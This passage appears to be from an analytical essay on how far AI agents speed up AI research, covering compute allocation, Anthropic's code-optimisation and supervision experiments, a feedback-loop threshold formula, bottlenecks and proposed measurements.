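Agents seem to help most when something breaks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers save the time they would have spent waiting for help, which a count of agent hours does not measure. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

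OpenAI's security measures provided some evidence about the value of compute. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, and work on other models absorbed about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for them, as expected if experiments were waiting for compute. OpenAI doesn't say how valuable those uses were, so this doesn't show how much faster the company would progress with more chips.

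OpenAI credits long-term research and investment in compute for most of the faster fall in its pre-training loss in 2026, so that fall doesn't settle the matter either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

### Optimising a measure and choosing a question

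Agents have made their clearest gains on problems where success is already defined. At each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs will not become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models is still informative because they all did the same task.

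This task suits an AI agent that can make many attempts. The agent changes the code, runs it, checks the running time and tries again. Each attempt takes little compute, and the running time shows immediately whether the change helped. Researchers have no similarly quick test of whether a new architecture will still be better at a thousand times the scale.

In another Anthropic project, the agents had more freedom. They proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers reached about 23% in around a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week,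 but at only about $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

Two other studies from 2026 seem to conflict. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had found methods that outperformed ideas from 28 people. In July, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had given unpublished research questions to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

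The results are compatible. An agreed measure of performance is enough to rank methods, but deciding whether a set of experiments answers an open question takes judgement about what the question was, which alternative explanations matter and when the evidence is strong enough. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail at this, but they show that agents can do all the engineering of a project and still not produce research that experts accept.

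Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

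Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Mythos Preview would win about 42% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence than the win rate, although it concerns choosing the next step in an investigation, not choosing which investigation to start.

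How much this weakness matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that. But Anthropic also says that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. If so, a company that used agents to end its labour shortage would still be short of chips. If the transformer supplied most of the software gains of the 2010s, a company with excellent automated engineers but no new idea of that size would lack the largest source of progress.

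### A feedback loop and its threshold

If AI systems do research, better systems should produce better research, which would produce still better systems. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether this loop could keep accelerating progress even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three effects:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

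Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency relative to that of research effort. The second term measures how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability, and the third measures how much a gain in capability raises research effort. If the product is below 1, each round of improvement adds less than the last and the acceleration fades.

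They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return to research of r = 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so research effort must double for every 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point.

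They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain in output, which works out to about 9% per point over those 16 points. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by only about 48%, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself.

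The 9% figure is shaky because the fourfold gain comes from the kind of survey that METR criticised, and that gain concerns Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. The gain is also in people's output, which is only one part of research effort. If labour has a weight of a quarter, a fourfold rise in output raises research effort about 1.4-fold, or 2% per point. But the 9% is an average, so the recent effect could be larger. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is probably rising.

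The assumed rate of software progress matters just as much. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that rate in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, gives these values for the strength of the loop.

| Gain in research effort over the 16 points | Software improves 3-fold a year | Software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

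One plausible change is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. The estimate is most useful for showing which quantities companies would need to measure.

### What could stop the loop

Even a loop that starts above the threshold can weaken. Cunningham and colleagues name several possible bottlenecks. People may still have to supply the judgement that agents lack. Companies may run short of chips for experiments, training or running the agents. Good data may also run out, although AI systems could help make some of it.

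AI may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use half the compute. If agents make one stage 100 times as efficient and cannot improve the other, total compute falls by slightly less than half. Progress would look very fast for a while and then stop. Gains from using each chip more fully also have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing architectures.

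For the same reason, AI could improve quickly at programming and mathematics and slowly at everything else. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Automated researchers could not easily create this data, because they would not know what success looks like in work they do not yet understand. This is a serious objection to the claim that automated research would soon produce systems that are good at everything, but a much weaker objection to the claim that it would produce better training code.

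Revenue could strengthen the loop, because more capable models bring in money that pays for chips and data. The extra compute could then speed up progress even if AI didn't make researchers any more productive.

### Capability and efficiency

A later estimate is closer to even odds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. It assumes that some tasks are beyond AI however many copies a company runs. Earlier models added all research labour together, which Tadepalli finds implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

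In this model, the tasks that only people can do limit research. With unlimited AI labour on the other tasks, people would move to the ones that remain, and research output could rise at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the output of people alone if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90%. But a company with a fixed number of chips has to spread them over more tasks as AI becomes able to do more. It approaches the limit only if AI also becomes cheaper to run. Lasting acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

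Tadepalli expresses each as a return that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimated return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for progress in the range of tasks and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for progress in efficiency. When Tadepalli drew each input at random from its uncertainty distribution, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

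The largest uncertainty is again the rate of software progress, for which published estimates differ by about a factor of ten. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and final training runs, so it shows what might happen if AI could replace human thinking and nothing else were scarce. People who stress trial and error would reject that assumption, and if they are right, the odds are lower than 49%.

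### A better test

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give their teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Doubling labour alone would reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, research effort would rise 1.33-fold if the elasticity were 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it were 2. A tenfold increase in labour would make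 the difference much larger. Few companies could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but a company could give some teams ten times as many AI agents.
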